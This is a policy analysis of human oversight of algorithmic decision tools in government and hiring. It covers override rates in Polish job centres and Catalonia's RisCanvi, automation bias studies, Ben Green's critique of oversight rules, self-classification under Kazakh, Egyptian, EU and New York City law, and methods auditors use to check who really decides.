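Low-autonomy grades and rules like Canada's for Levels III and IV rest on the assumption that a person who can depart from a machine's recommendation will do so when it is wrong. Researchers can partly test this by counting overrides, the cases in which a reviewer changes or rejects the machine's output. The field rates below range from under 1% to about 30%. Neither a low nor a high rate shows whether the reviewers helped, because an override can correct a mistake or introduce one.

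### Poland's job centres

In 2014 Poland gave its job centres a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles by their "employment potential". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how it worked in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The program scored 24 items. Eight of them, including age, sex and length of unemployment, came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest after an interview. The profile limited the help a person could apply for. About a third of people were assigned the third profile, and most of them got no support.

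Counsellors had the final say, so the program formally only advised them. They changed the profile in 0.58% of profiling cases. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how to do it but rarely did.

The software discouraged counsellors from changing the profile it assigned. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification and saw a warning that the system recorded every change, while accepting the profile required no explanation. Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, and in December of that year the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article from a group that investigates automated decisions, reports that counsellors overrode just under one in 100 profiles and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

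Still, the 0.58% override rate counts only the cases where staff openly contradicted the program, so it understates how much the counsellors influenced the results. One question asked what made it hard for the person to take up work, and the program offered 22 answers, none of which was homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people when she thought the real obstacle was that employers wanted a fixed address. Counsellors also described making sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. When a counsellor changes the outcome by adjusting an answer before the program calculates the score, the log shows only agreement.

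It also doesn't show that the program was accurate. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and 44% of local job centres called it useless in their daily work. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have set the scope of the data, and the government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

### RisCanvi in Catalonia's prisons

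Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate risks such as violent reoffending or breaking the terms of prison leave. Staff interview inmates and enter risk factors, and the program calculates a risk level. Professionals consider that level when deciding on leave, transfers and parole. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, about 100 of the 750 daily users are "validators", who check whether the risk level fits the information. An official in the Catalan justice department estimated that the validators' result matches the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases. That implies an override rate of 5% or less, but no count of cases accompanies the estimate.

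Much firmer figures exist for the algorithm's own errors. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit the Catalan authorities commissioned, covers 220,672 assessments of 44,605 inmates from 2010 to 2021. For violent reoffending, the auditors used a smaller group of inmates whom researchers had followed from their release in 2015 until 2020. About 6.8% of this group reoffended violently. The full version of RisCanvi had rated only 28% of the violent reoffenders as high-risk, along with about 10% of the people who did not reoffend violently.

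On these figures, the tool put roughly 14 in every 100 people on the wrong side of the high-risk line, missing five and wrongly flagging nine. Validators who changed five ratings in every 100 could have corrected little more than a third of those errors, even if they had picked every case perfectly. The comparison is rough, because the 95% estimate covers other risks and other inmates. Nor is every miss a failure of review, since nobody can foresee exactly who will reoffend. But the comparison does show that validators' ratings can closely match RisCanvi's and still be wrong.

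Staff sometimes had no current score to review. *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025), a report in the Catalan newspaper Ara, gives figures for 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022. About 79% of them had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had not yet done one or because the last one had expired after six months.

Martínez Cristóbal argues that human oversight is ineffective in practice for both RisCanvi and VioGén, a Spanish tool that estimates the danger to victims of gender violence. He blames automation bias and a culture of caution in public administration. Caution seems to fit parole especially well, because an official who releases someone with a high-risk rating may have to defend that choice for years, while one who follows the rating can point to the tool.

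### Where staff depart more often

Some American judges override recommendations far more often than the Polish counsellors did. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports a study in which judges followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for pretrial release decisions, 70% of the time. Part of the gap may be because judges have more standing to disagree with a score than the counsellors, who had a supervisor and a queue.

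Staff may also ration their disagreement. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models a caseworker who can make only a limited number of overrides in a given period and must choose when to use them. The paper tests the idea on homelessness services in St. Louis, comparing caseworkers' choices with a baseline rule that the researchers inferred from the data, so a departure from the rule was not necessarily a rejection of a machine's recommendation. When people left a programme and freed up places, caseworkers shifted their departures from the rule towards that programme. In the model, this happens because an override is easier to make and attracts less scrutiny when places are free. An override rate could therefore fall because shelters are full, even if the quality of the recommendations hasn't changed.

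### Following wrong advice

A reviewer can follow wrong advice, reject correct advice, or override advice in a biased way. A single override rate does not distinguish these errors, and fixing one can make another worse.

Automation bias is the usual explanation when people follow wrong advice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) distinguishes two forms. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a caseworker overlooks a forged payslip in a claim that the system did not flag. In a commission error, someone acts on wrong advice, as when a caseworker refuses a claim because of a high fraud score, even though a letter in the file clears the claimant.

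Experts make these errors too. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they really were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

One reason may be that software affects how sure people feel. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people online to predict strangers' incomes. Each made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI that stated its confidence, and another 40 alone. Their own confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed there in the final 40. Reviewers use their own doubts to decide which cases to check again, so if software changes those doubts without making the reviewers more accurate, they may recheck the wrong cases.

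Telling participants immediately whether they were right weakened the effect. Caseworkers rarely get such feedback, since many people whose claims are wrongly refused never appeal. Practice may not be enough either. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

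### Rejecting right advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. Each professional's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

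The researchers assigned 460 of the professionals to choose alone and gave 474 a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 got a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation, but people with an AI earned no more than people without one.

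Advice counts as "right" here if it predicted performance, and the generic AI based its predictions partly on gender and nationality. A recruiter who rejected that advice on principle did nothing wrong, even though they lost money by it.

Smaller studies of predictions about defendants had similar results. *Man and machine* cites one in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. In another, by Green and Chen, people with advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm.

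### Overriding in a biased way

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment favoured women and Germans when they decided without AI. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, even though they had been warned that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. They ignored much of its advice, but it still swayed their decisions, so disagreeing with it often did not protect against its bias.

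Participants who had said beforehand that they preferred men were more likely to choose men, and this influence was about as strong with either AI as with none. In interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

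Court records suggest that the problem extends beyond experiments. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. *Man and machine* cites a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice in sentencing. A judge might have a lawful reason to consider someone's age or job, but it is much harder to think of a lawful reason to consider race.

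### Green's case against human oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, used such evidence to argue that governments rely on human oversight without good reason. He examined 41 policy documents, including laws, proposals and guidelines. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

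Green first objects that little evidence supports any of these approaches. Bans on solely automated decisions encourage rubber-stamping, where people approve outputs without really examining them. Giving people real discretion does not solve the problem, because they are bad at telling good recommendations from bad ones. He is just as doubtful about "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that reviewers can disagree with the system, understand it and weigh other information. Judges can already disagree with risk scores, and often make worse decisions when they do. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. People who try to weigh all the information still tend to give extra weight to whatever the algorithm highlights.

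Checking an algorithm's predictions is also an awkward task for an agency's staff, since the agency usually adopted the algorithm because it predicts better than they do.

The second objection is that if oversight does not work, a rule that requires it makes a faulty system look safe. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a commercial risk tool, COMPAS, in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the tool is useful only if it changes some sentences, which is the effect that worried the court.

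Green argues that oversight rules also move blame downwards. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the companies behind the facial recognition system blamed its operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the people who chose to buy and use the system more responsible than the detective, but the detective had officially made the decision.

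His remedy is "institutional oversight", which puts the burden of proof on the agency before it adopts a system. The agency first has to show in writing that the use does not cross a red line, such as a violation of basic rights. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
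| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people and software are to share the work, the agency must also show that they perform well together. Green suggests experiments with ordinary people, then with practitioners, then monitoring once the system is in use. Finally, the public or an elected body has to approve the plan. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval for surveillance technology. Under Green's proposal, a benefit office would have to show, before launch, that its caseworkers decide claims better with the program than without it.

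### How far the criticism holds

Reviewers do sometimes catch errors. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, in the United States, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes about which families to investigate. *Man and machine* describes a 2025 study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, perhaps because they were better at picking out what mattered from the extra information they had. The sample is small, but if the result holds more widely, the choice of reviewer matters a good deal, and an average across all reviewers hides this.

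Much of the experimental evidence also comes from people who do not do the job. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi on crowdworkers and on a more selectively recruited group. The second group predicted more accurately on the same tasks. Results from crowdworkers may therefore make human review look worse than it is, although the record of judges and police officers gives little reason to assume that professionals avoid the same mistakes.

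Another difficulty is the standard of comparison. Green and Chen's participants did worse than the algorithm but better than people without it. If the realistic alternative is an unaided official, as it may be where the law requires a human decision, that is an improvement. The measure of success also matters. A judge who departs from a prediction of reoffending may be pursuing another legitimate aim, but a researcher who checks only the prediction will record a mistake. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial of algorithmic support in child protection, more usefully measures suspected maltreatment through hospital records, which tests whether children came to harm rather than who was right about the score.

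Green's claim that oversight rules protect faulty systems from challenge is plausible, but it rests on a few cases, and they conflict. The Catalan case supports it. AlgorithmWatch reports that an inmate would find it very difficult to appeal against RisCanvi's output because judges consider that the prison administration makes the decision. In Poland, though, campaigners, auditors and judges all challenged the profiling system, and a formal human decision did not protect it for long.

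Institutional oversight also has a limit, since someone still has to deal with cases that nobody foresaw. Green says explicitly that letting algorithms operate alone is not the answer. The disagreement is about who has to prove what, and Green has the better argument. An agency that relies on its reviewers to catch errors ought to have some evidence that they do.

About six years of research on risk scores may not predict how caseworkers react to newer systems, such as a language model that drafts a well-written refusal with reasons. A draft letter gives the reviewer more to check than a number does, but it may also be more persuasive. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) found that 41% of the papers they reviewed drew broader conclusions than the system studied could support.

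### What helps reviewers

Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. In the benefit office, a caseworker would read the file and record "grant" or "refuse" before seeing the program's answer. This takes longer, so it would not have worked in the Polish job centres, where 69% of interviews in 2015 lasted four minutes at most. Most other ways of improving review also depend on having enough time, though more time may not improve review by itself.

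Feedback also looks promising. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, it reduced the influence of the AI's confidence. Professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. An office could tell caseworkers the outcomes of appeals, but they would still get no feedback on decisions that nobody appealed.

Training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it, according to Green. Explanations have been less effective, and in one study greater transparency about a model made people less able to detect its errors. This conflicts with the expectation in some laws that reviewers will do better once they can interpret a system's output.

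Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override. This might discourage biased or careless overrides, and Green recommends testing it. But Poland's experience suggests that when only disagreement with the machine needs a justification, agreeing becomes easier. An office could ask for a short reason for agreeing as well as disagreeing, at least for refusals.

It may also help to give people the work they are better placed to do. In the RisCanvi study's focus groups, professionals did not want a fully automated system but saw uses for the software in training, standardising assessments and double-checking difficult cases. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly suggest limiting overrides to factors that only a person can judge.

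### When few overrides are enough

A low override rate is reasonable if the machine is rarely wrong. Suppose a program gives the right answer on 98 of every 100 benefit claims. A perfect caseworker would override two. A caseworker who overrides ten rejects at least eight correct answers, so even if they also catch both of the program's mistakes, the office ends up with eight errors instead of two. For a yes-or-no decision, overrides improve accuracy only if the machine was wrong in more than half of the cases the reviewer changed.

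Guidance that treats frequent agreement with the machine as a sign of automation can backfire. Green notes that European and British regulators have issued such guidance. A caseworker who feels obliged to disagree now and then, to prove that a person is deciding, will mostly do harm if the program's recommendations are good.

Some mistakes are worse than others, so accuracy is not the only consideration. If the office considers a wrongful refusal four times as bad as a wrongful payment, a caseworker should overturn a refusal whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds one in five. Most of those overrides would be mistaken, but the office would still do less harm overall.

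All this assumes that there is a right answer and that someone has measured how often the program gives it. There is a right answer to whether the woman worked enough weeks to qualify, but deciding whether she had a good reason to leave her job takes judgement, as did assessing the "employment potential" of people in Poland. On such questions, it isn't reassuring that people almost always agree with a program.

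An average can also hide where a program fails. Suppose it makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 claims, and 10 of them are in the claims of the 50 people who had two employers. A caseworker who closely reads only those 50 files could catch half the mistakes while overriding only 1% of the program's recommendations.

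## Who assigns the grade, and what happens if it is wrong?

The organisation that owns, supplies or uses an AI system usually assigns its grade or tier, a practice called *self-classification*. In Singapore an organisation places its own decisions on the risk matrix, in Canada a department fills in its own questionnaire, and in Dubai whoever writes a report chooses its icons. The same organisation pays for whatever a stricter grade requires. If a benefit office calls its program an adviser when caseworkers approve every refusal without reading it, the label will stay wrong until someone outside the office notices and has the power to change it.

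### Kazakhstan's missing grader

Under Article 17(1) of the Republic of Kazakhstan's AI law, a system's owner or possessor assigns its risk level, following state rules for classifying information technology. The next paragraph defines the three autonomy grades but does not specify who assigns them. The owner is the obvious candidate, since the owner also keeps the system's documentation. But the paragraph does not require the owner to record a grade, so a system might have none until a dispute about it reaches an official or a court.

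The grade has little effect under the law itself, because only a high grade leads to special rules, and those rules have to come from other laws. The stricter they are, the more an owner gains by grading the system medium instead of high.

Article 13 gives a central government body "control and supervisory functions" over AI. These are broad enough to include questioning a grade, but the law sets out no procedure for doing so. The same body approves the criteria for what counts as an AI system, and a program that does not meet them needs no grade.

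Audits are unlikely to catch a wrong grade either. Article 19 requires an audit only when an owner wants a high-risk system on an official list of "trusted" systems. An owner who rates a system as medium-risk cannot apply for the list, so never faces this audit. Article 20 adds two points to an ordinary information-system audit, which are whether the training data are sound and lawfully used and whether the system has any prohibited capabilities. An auditor could cover both without checking whether anyone can cancel a refusal. The amending law of June 2026 changes the paragraph on general audit rules, but the editorial notes show no change to the two added points.

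Article 30 leaves penalties to other laws. The state could fine an owner for a wrong autonomy grade only if another law made misgrading an offence, which is awkward when no one has a clear duty to grade. Article 18 may be a better route. It requires owners to assess a system's risks at least once a year, including the risks of foreseeable misuse. Approving recommendations unread is a foreseeable misuse of a program meant to advise caseworkers, so an official could criticise the owner's risk assessment without first proving that the grade was wrong.

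People who suffer damage can also claim compensation under the Civil Code, and the grade might then serve as evidence. An owner who called a system medium-autonomy has in effect stated that people can correct its decisions, so a judge could ask why nobody corrected the one that caused the damage.

### Egypt's levers over its own projects

Egypt's charter does not grade autonomy, but a government project can still fail to provide the final human determination the charter calls for. Although the charter is not binding, the National Council for AI included some ways to influence government projects, starting with an impact assessment before each one begins.

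The assessment has seven questions. They cover whether AI is the best way to solve the problem, whether the data are ready, whether the underlying process works, the project's cost and any job losses, its social effects, its environmental effects, and whether the data are diverse enough. None covers whether a person or the machine decides. A program that refuses claims overnight could pass without anyone mentioning that no caseworker sees them. One assessor might raise this under social effects, while another might mention only faster payments there.

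Officials may approve an AI project only if its benefits outweigh its costs compared with a solution that does not use AI. Having a caseworker read each refusal would count mainly as a cost in that comparison, because none of the questions covers the value of the reading. Adding one question about who decides each case and who can reverse the decision would fix this with little extra work.

Supervision by the communications ministry is a stronger check, since the ministry should also commission the projects and can presumably refuse one. It reports on them periodically to the council. But a ministry that finds fault with a program it commissioned is criticising its own work. The charter says government projects should use open-source and non-proprietary technology until a national AI platform is ready, so the ministry could inspect the software to see whether it sends refusals without waiting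 for approval.

Certification could also extend to private companies. The charter leaves certification to the regulators in each field, who are to ensure safety, transparency, robustness and reliability. Human determination is not on that list, so a health or banking regulator would have to add it.

The "dual-check" in Egypt's non-binding 2026 guide combines a technical audit with an ethical assessment. The audit could establish whether the benefit program acts before a caseworker approves, and the assessment could consider whether that is acceptable for people with no other income. But the check applies only after someone has placed the program in the high-risk orange tier. If the agency describes the program as an ordinary software tool, it goes in the green tier and the check does not apply.

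### Public labels and registers

Publishing a grade at least lets outsiders dispute it. Dubai's government bodies must put the human–machine icons on their research and publications. A reader who finds invented references in a report labelled "human led" can ask how the authors chose that icon, but cannot prove that another one was right without seeing the drafts.

Registers do the same for software that affects the public, as long as agencies fill them in. Canadian departments publish their completed impact assessments, and in November 2025 the government added a wider register with more than 400 AI systems. The UK expects central departments to publish a record of any tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences a decision about them, but its register held only 33 records in January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The Dutch national audit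 office counted 433 AI systems in central government in 2024 and found about 5% of them in the country's public algorithm register.

The Dutch figure is the most informative of these because the auditors made their own count. Canada's total is much larger than Britain's, but we can't tell from it how many systems are missing. New York City's list has the same problem. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a state audit noting that the city relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools, which shows that the list is growing but not that it is complete.

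The British rule also leaves each department to judge whether a tool "significantly" influences decisions. A department that believes its caseworkers, not the tool, make the decisions may not register the tool, in which case no one checks whether the department is right.

### The EU's exemption for software that only helps

The EU AI Act divides the job of classification. Lawmakers list the high-risk uses, such as assessing benefit claims. A supplier can then argue that its product, although on the list, does too little to count. Article 6(3), which appears as amended in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The supplier must intend the system to do one of the following:

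- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already done;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- carry out a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people. A program that scores the woman's claim for fraud would therefore be high-risk even if caseworkers ignored the score. A program that only sorts her documents into folders would probably be exempt.

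A program that summarises a claimant's file on half a page is hard to classify. The supplier can call this preparation, but a caseworker with three minutes per claim may read only the summary. If it leaves out a letter from the claimant's employer, that omission may decide the claim.

Suppliers have a good reason to choose the lighter description, because an exempt system does not have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight. A supplier that says people make the decisions can therefore avoid the duty to equip them to make those decisions.

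The European Commission has tried to narrow this opening. It was due to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026 and published a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. Under the draft, as quoted by Enzai, a company that writes about AI compliance, the four conditions "must be interpreted narrowly". According to the law firm Freshfields, human involvement cannot by itself keep a system out of the high-risk class, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, gives the example of recruitment software, which can be high-risk even if it only supports a recruiter.

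Both firms add that human involvement may still help a supplier argue for the exemption, so the draft weakens the incentive to stress the person's role but does not remove it. The draft also guards against suppliers splitting a program into several small tools that each look harmless. An article on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, explains that authorities would assess the combined system if its joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual.

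A supplier who claims the exemption must write down its assessment before selling the system, register the system and, if a national authority asks, hand over the assessment. The 2026 amendments changed the registration requirement, as Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) notes, but the duty to register remains.

An authority that has sufficient reason to doubt a supplier's claim that its system is not high-risk must evaluate the system itself, according to the text of Article 80 on the legal information site Better Regulation. If it finds the system high-risk, it orders the supplier to comply by a deadline. The European Commission's *Article 80* page says suppliers can be fined for missing that deadline or for misclassifying a system to avoid the requirements. A supplier who made an honest mistake therefore gets a chance to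 correct it. Deliberate misclassification may be difficult to prove, since the authority has to show why the supplier chose the lighter class, and the supplier's own written assessment will often be the main evidence. Authorities can also use the EU's database to decide which systems to check, according to the text of the article on activeMind.legal.

Two gaps remain. A supplier that believes its product is not on the list has nothing to register. The supplier also classifies the product by its intended purpose, usually without seeing the office where caseworkers will use it. The agency, which knows how much time caseworkers have per file, does not make this classification.

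Nobody can yet measure how well these rules work, because the duties that a misclassified system would escape do not apply to the listed uses until December 2027.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has had a similar exemption since July 2023, and researchers and auditors have measured the results. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that, under Local Law 144, employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The law is much narrower than the national documents, but its scope also depends on how much of the decision software makes.

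The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's own judgement. Under the department's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that an employer who weighs a score equally with a couple of other factors is therefore outside the law. As a result, one employer may need an audit for software that another can use without one.

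A software score can decide who is hired even when it has the same weight as the other criteria. Suppose an employer adds up three marks out of ten, for an interview, references and a software score. Interviewers and referees are polite and give everyone a seven or an eight, while the software's scores run from one to ten. The human marks for any two candidates can differ by at most two points in total, so whenever their software scores differ by more than that, the candidate with the higher software score wins. The employer can still say that the law does not apply, because on paper no criterion outweighs the others.

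### What employers did

Researchers at Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports tested compliance a few months after enforcement began. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, along with their pages on two job sites, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time.

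These numbers do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may have used no such tool, or decided that their tool was not covered. Others may have sent notices only to people who applied, and the students did not apply. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has violated the law or is exempt from it. The sample also leaned towards professional jobs, because the researchers drew it partly from companies that hire Cornell graduates.

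The team wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right, but job seekers had no formal way to challenge the claim. One employer posted a bias audit but added a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool fell outside the law.

The published audits looked suspiciously good. They report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects or favourably scores one group divided by the rate for the most favoured group. If software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, and only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below it. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail this test, and some of them had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish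 it.

Playing down the software's role can make financial sense for an employer. It saves the cost of the audit and avoids publishing a bad ratio, which people suing the employer for discrimination might use as evidence. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and discrimination cases can cost much more.

Publication remained rare after the first months. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of America's largest companies, had audits they could find, although more than 98% used applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. The law may not cover much of that software, so the gap does not measure violations. The search took hundreds of hours,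 partly because the city keeps no central collection and some companies replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

### What the city did

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city staff reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. The city staff had not used their department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

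The system depended on complaints, but when the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department responsible. Complaints were bound to be scarce anyway, because a rejected candidate rarely knows that software scored the application, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score.

The comparison of 32 audits also understates the problem, because it covered only companies that had published an audit. It could not detect a company that had wrongly decided the law did not apply to it. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Those might show how a manager actually uses a score.

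### The case for letting owners grade themselves

Despite these results, there are good reasons for self-classification. *Null Compliance* itself notes that regulators commonly let companies work out whether a rule applies to them. Having officials grade every system instead would take a lot of staff time. If a country had 10,000 AI systems and an official needed one working day to grade each, one round would take about 45 years of staff time. Offices also change how they use a program, for example when they cut the number of caseworkers, so the officials would soon have to start again.

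Owners also know more than a regulator about how their programs are used. Whether a clerk may depart from the program's answer depends on job descriptions, managers' habits and software settings, and a regulator would have to ask the owner about these.

Officials would not necessarily do a better job either. Officials in New York missed most of the problems in documents that were already public. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance made the AI Act more burdensome than expected. A regulator that had to approve every grade before launch could hold up useful, harmless software for months.

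The argument from knowledge is the strongest of these, but it is a reason for the owner to supply the facts, not to draw the legal conclusion from them. A benefit office could report who may refuse a claim, how many files each caseworker handles and who can reverse a decision, and a public rule could turn those answers into a grade. Canada's questionnaire works roughly like this. A department can still give misleading answers, but a false statement about caseload is easier to expose than a generous reading of "substantially assist".

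The New York researchers would go further and define a law's scope by what a tool does, so any software that ranks job applicants would be covered, however much weight the employer said it gave the ranking. This would remove most of the argument over which tools are covered, and a central database of audits would show who had complied. But because such a rule no longer grades by who decides, an employer whose managers rank every candidate themselves before looking at the software's list would have the same duties as one whose managers simply accept the list.

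One compromise is to base the initial grade on what the program does and let its owner argue for a lower one. The EU already does something similar for software in products such as machinery. Software that a supplier sells purely for convenience does not count as a safety component, but if its failure would endanger health or safety, it counts however the supplier describes it. Under a similar rule for autonomy grades, a program that scores or ranks people would count as the decision-maker by default. The benefit office could claim the lower grade for its fraud score only with evidence that caseworkers really decide.

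## How can an auditor check who really decides?

An auditor can start with the grade the owner declared and look for facts that contradict it. Suppose the benefit office declared its program low-autonomy, meaning that the program recommends and a caseworker always makes the final choice. The evidence comes from system permissions, logs, the time staff spend on each case, interviews, and test cases with planted errors. It is best collected in that order, because permissions are quick to check and can settle the matter. If refusals go out without a caseworker's approval, the auditor has little reason to ask how carefully caseworkers read them.

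### What the software can do alone

The auditor needs to know whether the program's output can take effect without approval. The manual may be out of date, so it is better to test the system. In a copy of it, the auditor enters an invented claim, waits for the program to recommend a refusal and does not respond to the recommendation. If a refusal letter is in the outgoing post three days later, a declared grade that requires human approval is wrong.

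The auditor then logs in with an ordinary caseworker's account and tries to grant the claim against the recommendation. If the system requires a manager's code, the caseworker may have less authority than the job description suggests. The auditor also looks for a button that approves a whole batch at once, and for accounts that let other software give approval.

Government auditors already examine access rights. *Understanding algorithms* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2021) presents an audit framework that covers access controls as well as governance, data, privacy and ethics. One lesson from using the framework, according to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, is that different people use several algorithms at different stages of a process. An auditor who checks the permissions of only one program can therefore misjudge who decides. For example, an earlier program may have sent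 a claim to a queue where staff can only refuse it or ask for more documents.

A permissions test can disprove a low grade but cannot confirm one, because it shows only whether staff can change a decision before it takes effect. The auditor also needs evidence that staff review every case. Under the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), occasional spot checks are not meaningful human involvement, because the unchecked decisions have none.

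### Logs, time and interviews

A useful log records the program's original recommendation, the final outcome, who approved it and when, and which documents that person opened. ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's audit toolkit, tells organisations to log every override along with the reason. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool from the data protection supervisor for the EU's institutions, goes further. It includes analysing all overrides and auditing a fixed share of decision logs, for example 10%, with both favourable and unfavourable outcomes in the sample. A sample of mostly favourable outcomes could miss refusals that nobody had read.

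Logs show how often people agree with the software but not why. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an external audit of VioGén, the Spanish tool for gender violence cases, which found that police followed its recommendations 95% of the time. EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers use their own judgement. An auditor can learn more from a record of which documents a caseworker opened, because someone who never opened the file cannot have weighed its contents, although opening it doesn't prove they read it.

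Time per case is similarly limited as evidence. If nobody can read a claim in under ten minutes and a caseworker closes one every two minutes, most claims go unread. But a recorded time of ten minutes doesn't prove that the caseworker read the claim, because they may have been on the phone. Averages also hide the difference between an office that spends four minutes on every file and one that studies a few and barely looks at the rest.

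Interviews can uncover pressures that leave no trace in the software. EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. It compared tax data with the income welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but investigations found that many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. In some Polish job centres, local managers discouraged counsellors from overriding the system, or even prohibited it. An auditor who checked only the software's permissions would have concluded that these counsellors were free to disagree.

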